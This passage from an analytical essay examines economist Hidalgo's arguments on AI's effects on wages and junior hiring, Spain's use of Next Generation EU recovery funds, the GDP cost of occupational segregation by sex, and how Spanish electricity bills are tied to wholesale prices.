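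Automation can lower pay even for people who stay in the same job. Cabrales points out that it can raise or lower the experience a job requires, with counterintuitive effects on wages and employment. If AI takes over the easy tasks, fewer people are qualified for the rest, and pay may rise while the number of jobs falls. If it takes over the hard tasks, more people can do the job, and pay may fall while employment rises. Satellite navigation had roughly the second effect on taxi driving, because drivers no longer had to memorise the streets.

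Governments that adopted Hidalgo's proposal to encourage AI that complements people would have to choose between groups of workers, and that general aim does not help them do so. In a February 2026 paper summarised by Conversable Economist, Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson define pro-worker technology as technology that makes human skills and expertise more valuable. A tool that lets a nurse do part of a doctor's work makes the nurse's skills more valuable but may make the doctor's less so.

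Physical jobs may not offer displaced workers good pay either. The expert interviewed by Fundación la Caixa thought that algorithms and robots would not replace workers in elderly care or hospitality, but that these workers' wages might stagnate. If office workers who lose their jobs also look for work in these sectors, the competition would push wages down.

### Young people and the chance to learn

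New employees usually get the simpler tasks, such as first drafts, routine code and background research. They do this work slowly, but they learn from it. If AI does these tasks, a firm can save money by hiring fewer beginners and keeping its experienced staff, who can judge the AI's work. Cabrales calls the result a bias towards seniority and thinks it may make getting hired harder for junior workers.

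The best-known measurement is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, which uses American records from ADP, a large payroll company. They found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations was stable or grew. The data end in mid-2025, and part of the fall may reflect the slump in technology hiring after the pandemic boom, but the difference between age groups is what one would expect from Hidalgo's argument.

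If the pattern lasts, it would eventually hurt employers too, because experienced workers all start as beginners. A single firm has little reason to solve the problem, since a competitor can hire away the people it trains. Hidalgo and his co-authors described a similar problem in 2010, when they blamed temporary contracts for keeping young Spanish graduates from building up experience. Retraining, his main proposal for displaced workers, would not do much for people who have never had a job, and subsidised apprenticeships would suit them better.

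### Is AI like earlier machines?

The most serious objection to Hidalgo's argument is that history may be a poor guide to AI. A power loom could weave cloth but could not do the jobs in shops and offices that a richer economy created. AI that can learn most work done on a computer might take the new jobs as well as the old ones. Extra demand would then lead firms to buy more AI instead of hiring people, as in the ten-out-of-ten case in the table, but across much of the economy.

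Many economists now doubt that the past is a sufficient guide. *Economistas y premios Nobel piden crear nuevas políticas ante el impacto económico* (Vazquez, 2026) reports on *We Must Act Now*, a July 2026 statement by more than 200 economists and researchers, including 15 Nobel laureates. They think that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and that current institutions are not ready. Some of them work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which gives them inside knowledge of the technology but also a stake in how important it seems. A larger transformation would not necessarily reduce the number of jobs, but it makes the experience of the past two centuries less reassuring.

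Philippe Aghion, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, has made an argument similar to Hidalgo's. He told an audience in Barcelona in June 2026 that AI would destroy jobs at first and later create new occupations and more growth. He made this conditional on suitable education and labour policies, as Vazquez (2026) reported in *¿La IA te dejará sin empleo?*. The 2018 synopsis sets no such condition when it claims that technology ends up creating more jobs, but Hidalgo's calls for legislation and retraining suggest that he would accept one.

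He could also reply with the theory of comparative advantage. Even if AI were better than people at everything, computing power would be limited, so it would make sense to use AI where its advantage was greatest and leave the rest to people. This is a sound argument that jobs would survive, but not that they would pay well. If AI can do an hour's work for €2, an employer has no reason to pay a person more than €2 for the same hour, unless customers want a human being.

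Under comparative advantage, people still have work but their pay is uncertain, which supports Hidalgo's 2026 position better than the optimism of the 2018 synopsis.

High employment today does not show whether Hidalgo or his critics are right, because both can expect most people to be working as long as AI cannot do a few important tasks in most jobs. Their predictions differ only once AI can do those tasks, and the table suggests that jobs could then disappear quickly.

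## Policy reports and newspaper columns

Hidalgo's most detailed policy work outside automation is about how Spain has spent its European recovery money. He thinks the money has done little for productivity so far. He has also taken positions in the press on women's jobs and electricity bills.

### The European recovery funds

Next Generation EU, the pandemic recovery fund, pays grants and loans in instalments as governments complete the reforms and investments agreed with Brussels. Spain could have drawn about €160 billion. It asked for only a quarter of the loans on offer, which cut its share to €103 billion, or 6.1% of its 2025 GDP, according to Funcas (2026), the research foundation of Spain's savings banks.

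EsadeEcPol's Funds Observatory tracks the grants, but not the loans, in an online database. The database's web page, *NextGenEU Tracker* (2026), names Hidalgo and Javier Martínez as the developers. EsadeEcPol compiled its own data because no public source brought all the calls and awards together, according to Santander's *Execution rate of NextGen EU Funds in Spain*. The economy ministry now has a similar tool, ELISA.

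The team collects records from the national subsidy database and from public procurement websites. It removes calls that only move money from one public body to another, then looks up each recipient's industry in a company database. The tracker counts money called, which firms and others can apply or bid for, and money awarded. It doesn't measure payments or results, because an award is a promise to pay and the recipient can still withdraw.

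In April 2026 Hidalgo, Galindo and Martínez (2026), in *Evolución de los Fondos Next-Gen EU en España*, published the latest count. Jorge Galindo is the director of EsadeEcPol. Hidalgo compared their figures with the government's in an essay for EY's *Radar Next Generation EU* (2026), a magazine from the consultancy involved in the observatory. Funcas counted actual spending in *Los fondos europeos explican entre el 10% y el 14% del crecimiento* (2026). How much Spain has used depends heavily on the stage at which one counts:

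| Stage | Amount | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called | €90.7 billion | 12 March 2026 | Hidalgo and colleagues |
| Awarded | €63.4 billion | 12 March 2026 | Hidalgo and colleagues |
| Awarded, by the government's count | €67.0 billion | 31 March 2026 | EY |
| Committed | €57.4 billion | End of 2025 | Funcas |
| Spent, in national accounts | About €39 billion | End of 2025 | Funcas |

Hidalgo and his co-authors warned that Spain had less than six months to close a €27 billion gap between the funding offered in calls and the funding awarded. That figure probably overstates the money at risk, because public bodies had offered more than the roughly €80 billion Spain has in grants. Measured against that €80 billion, the sum still to be awarded was closer to €17 billion. One likely reason for the excess is that public bodies offer the same money again when nobody suitable applies. The first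 call for electric vehicle projects left almost 30% of its funds unassigned, and the government had to relax the rules and launch new rounds.

The deadline passed on 31 August. A few days later, an economist at the IESE business school estimated in Ara's *Have the Next Generation funds increased productivity?* (2026) that 75% to 80% of the funds had already been allocated.

### Who received the money

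Hidalgo and colleagues found in their April brief that 1% of recipients got 71.4% of the money awarded. The average award in that top group was about 2,310 times the average around the median. They describe a fast lane for large projects and a slow one for thousands of tiny grants, such as those that help small firms buy software.

The concentration is real, but it is weak evidence of unfairness because some projects, such as a high-speed railway, cost far more than others, such as a shop's website. Hidalgo's comparison by firm size is more useful. Large companies, 0.4% of the total, received 45.7% of spending commitments, while firms with fewer than ten employees, 89.3% of the total, received about 10%. Some of that difference is to be expected, since large companies also employ far more than 0.4% of workers. In the same magazine, the economy minister, Carlos Cuerpo, wrote that 70% of recipients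 were small and medium-sized firms, which is compatible with Hidalgo's figures because those measure the amount of money committed, not the number of recipients.

Construction firms received more than €13 billion, against €705 million for education and €567 million for health. The authors, including Hidalgo, who has studied the value of education for years, ask whether Spain has put physical capital ahead of human capital. The question is fair, but it can't be answered from these figures, because the tracker classifies money by the recipient's industry. A builder who renovates a school counts as construction. The construction total also includes railways and energy-saving work on homes.

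Construction's share of the total is also uncertain. Hidalgo's essay gives it as 20.5% in the text and 43.3% in a chart. The 20.5% is a share of everything awarded, whereas the sectors in the chart add up to only €30 billion.

In the regional ranking, Andalusia came second in total awards, with €3.1 billion, but sixteenth of nineteen territories per head, with €365 against €732 in the Basque Country. These figures cover only calls by regional bodies, which account for about €22 billion, roughly a third of all awards, so they exclude anything Andalusian firms won from the central government. The brief also emphasizes Andalusia's lead in information and communications, where it received €311 million against €231 million each for Madrid and Catalonia. Per head, that is about €37 for Andalusia, €34 for Madrid and €30 for Catalonia, so Andalusia's lead over Madrid is small.

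Based on their findings, Hidalgo and colleagues recommended much simpler procedures, technical teams to help small municipalities, less duplicated auditing, and an evaluation of what the money had changed. The first and last recommendations are in tension, because simpler procedures move money faster but also make it easier to pay for projects that firms would have carried out anyway.

Hidalgo's criticism is milder than that of the political opposition. The brief credits the government with substantial progress, while *Fondos Next Generation EU* (2026), published by FAES, a foundation with roots in the conservative Partido Popular, calls the programme a lost historic opportunity and its management opaque. The two are closer on the government's decision to give up some €60 billion in loans. The government said it could borrow almost as cheaply by itself. Hidalgo and his co-authors accept this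 financial argument but also see the decision as a symptom of how hard Spain found it to spend the money.

### Productivity

Hidalgo has been writing about Spain's weak productivity since his research on computers and employment. In the mid-2026 essay for EY, he describes the recent expansion as "extensive growth, not intensive". If an economy goes from 100 workers producing €6 million to 110 producing €6.6 million, it has grown by 10%, but output per worker has not changed. Spain has come close to this, as GDP per worker had risen by only 0.2% since before the pandemic, according to the BBVA Research figures he uses, although the economy grew by 2.8% in 2025 alone.

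He gives three other pieces of evidence that the funds have not changed much:

- Estimates by research institutes put the productivity gain from the funds at 0.4 to 0.6 points of GDP.
- At the end of 2025, private business investment was still 3.3% below its 2019 level in real terms.
- Spain had completed 87% of the promised reforms but only 35% of the investments.

The last two figures probably count milestones rather than euros, since Hidalgo combines them into an overall completion rate of 54%. One of the unfinished investments was the government's €12 billion microchip programme, which had not yet produced a new chip factory.

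Hidalgo suspects that some companies used public money for projects they had already planned. Economists call this crowding out, and it would explain why investment stayed low while subsidies rose. But high interest rates or uncertainty could have had the same effect. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing firms that received grants with similar firms that did not. Hidalgo writes only that the signs are compatible with substitution.

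GDP per worker is also an imprecise measure of the funds' effect. Immigration has helped employment grow quickly, and if many immigrants start in low-paid services, average output per worker can stagnate even while existing firms improve. Taken at face value, his own figures suggest that productivity would have fallen slightly without the funds, but that inference is weak because the two estimates come from different institutions and may not cover the same period.

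Hidalgo acknowledges some progress. Employment in the thirteen most technology-intensive industries rose by 277,000 from December 2020, and spending on research and development rose from 1.24% of GDP in 2019 to 1.50% in 2024, well below the EU average of 2.24%. He thinks the funds may have contributed, but that the change is too small to count as a new economic model.

Funcas reached a similar conclusion. It attributed 10% to 14% of average annual growth between 2021 and 2025 to the funds but found that they had not yet had a transforming effect. Its earlier analysis, *NextGen EU funds* (2025), found that about a quarter of the money had gone to current expenditure, which rarely raises productivity for long.

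Cuerpo replies, in essence, that it is too early to judge. He cites a Funcas estimate that the plan will have raised GDP by 3.4% by 2031, mostly through reforms. Rafael Doménech of BBVA Research, another contributor to the magazine, also expects reforms to matter more than investments in the long run, but he sees no substantial change in productivity since the pandemic. If they are right about reforms, Hidalgo's 87% completion rate is more encouraging than he suggests. But it is a weak guide to the eventual effect, because a law can be complete on paper long before it changes how firms behave.

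### The cost of separating women's and men's jobs

On 6 April 2022 Hidalgo wrote in El País that women's occupational segregation costs Spain "no less than 6% of GDP" every year, which would be about €80 billion. Segregation here means that women and men work in different occupations and industries, for example in care homes and on building sites. The record of the column in EsadeEcPol's *In the media* includes the figure but not how it was calculated.

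He had already worked on studies of labour costs by gender in Andalusia in 2010. Labour costs are what an employer pays for a worker, including social contributions. They can show a gap between men and women, but estimating the GDP lost because of that gap requires further assumptions.

A common approach is to estimate how much the economy would produce if women had the same jobs as men. Suppose 50 men and 50 women work in two industries. Each job produces €70,000 a year in the first industry and €50,000 in the second. Thirty of the men and twelve of the women work in the first. Total output is €5.84 million. If eighteen more women moved to the first industry, matching the men, output would rise by about 6%, to €6.2 million.

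The calculation assumes that the eighteen newcomers would produce as much as the people already there. They would need equipment and customers, and prices might fall as output grew. If each added €60,000 instead of €70,000, the gain would be only 3%. The calculation also assumes that the first industry can grow. If women and men swapped existing jobs until each industry was evenly mixed, output would stay at €5.84 million.

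A swap can still raise output if it puts people in jobs that suit them better. If discrimination or custom leads a woman who would have made a good engineer to become a clerk, the economy can lose output even if a man fills the engineering post. Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues estimated that better use of the talents of women and black Americans explained 20% to 40% of the growth in US market output per person between 1960 and 2010. This is a stronger argument for Hidalgo's position than the accounting exercise, though it depends on estimating talent, which can't be observed directly.

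Published figures on women and GDP often measure something broader than segregation. PwC's *Índice ClosinGap sobre el coste de oportunidad de la desigualdad de género* (2022) combines women's lower participation in the labour market, their shorter hours and their concentration in less productive industries. Women were 51.4% of Spain's working-age population but contributed 41.4% of GDP. A comparison reported by El Cronista estimated that closing the gaps in participation and hours would raise Spain's GDP per head by about 8% by 2060. Neither figure confirms the 6%, because most or all of the effect comes from women working more rather than changing occupation.

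Researchers can measure segregation itself more reliably. In *Occupational Segregation by Sex*, Ibáñez and Tejero (2025) used several indices to describe Spain in 2022. One was the dissimilarity index, the share of women who would have to change occupation to match the distribution of men, which is 36% in the example above. The index does not measure the economic cost of segregation.

Hidalgo's broad claim that segregation wastes talent and lowers output is plausible. The words "no less than" are harder to defend because they make 6% a minimum, and reasonable changes to the assumptions can halve a figure of this kind.

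### Electricity bills

On the day of the El País column, the French newspaper Le Figaro quoted Hidalgo on electricity prices, which had soared after Russia invaded Ukraine. He said that Spain linked consumers' bills directly to the wholesale market, and that most neighbouring countries had a weaker link or none. EsadeEcPol includes the quotation in its list of media mentions.

He was describing the regulated tariff (PVPC), which had followed the hourly wholesale price since 2014. When the market price doubled, so did the energy part of the bill. In France, the government set a regulated price and limited its increase.

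The point was correct for people on the regulated tariff, but only about a third of Spanish households were on it. Most of the others had fixed-price contracts and felt the increase only when they renewed. Until 2023, Spain's consumer price index counted only the regulated tariff for electricity, so official inflation exaggerated what the average household paid. A direct link also has advantages, since customers benefit at once when prices fall and have a reason to use power when it is cheap.

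Spain has since weakened the link. In June 2022 it joined Portugal in capping the price of gas used to generate electricity, a measure that expired at the end of 2023. In 2024 the government made a lasting change by basing part of the regulated tariff on futures, which are contracts that fix a price in advance. Their weight in the tariff was 25% in 2024, 40% in 2025 and 55% in 2026.

If the wholesale price doubles and futures prices stay the same, a monthly bill of €60, half of it for energy, rises to €90 under the old formula and €73.50 under the 2026 formula. If high prices last, new futures contracts become more expensive and the bill under the 2026 formula rises toward €90. Customers also wait longer for lower bills when wholesale prices fall.

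The wholesale price depends less on gas than it used to. All generators receive the price of the most expensive plant needed to meet demand, which used to be a gas plant most of the time. Cuerpo wrote in EY's magazine that gas set the price in about 75% of hours in 2019 but only 9% in the first months of 2026, thanks to renewable energy. The drop probably overstates the decline in gas's influence, because owners of hydroelectric dams, who can save their water and sell the power later, often ask for nearly as much as a gas plant would.
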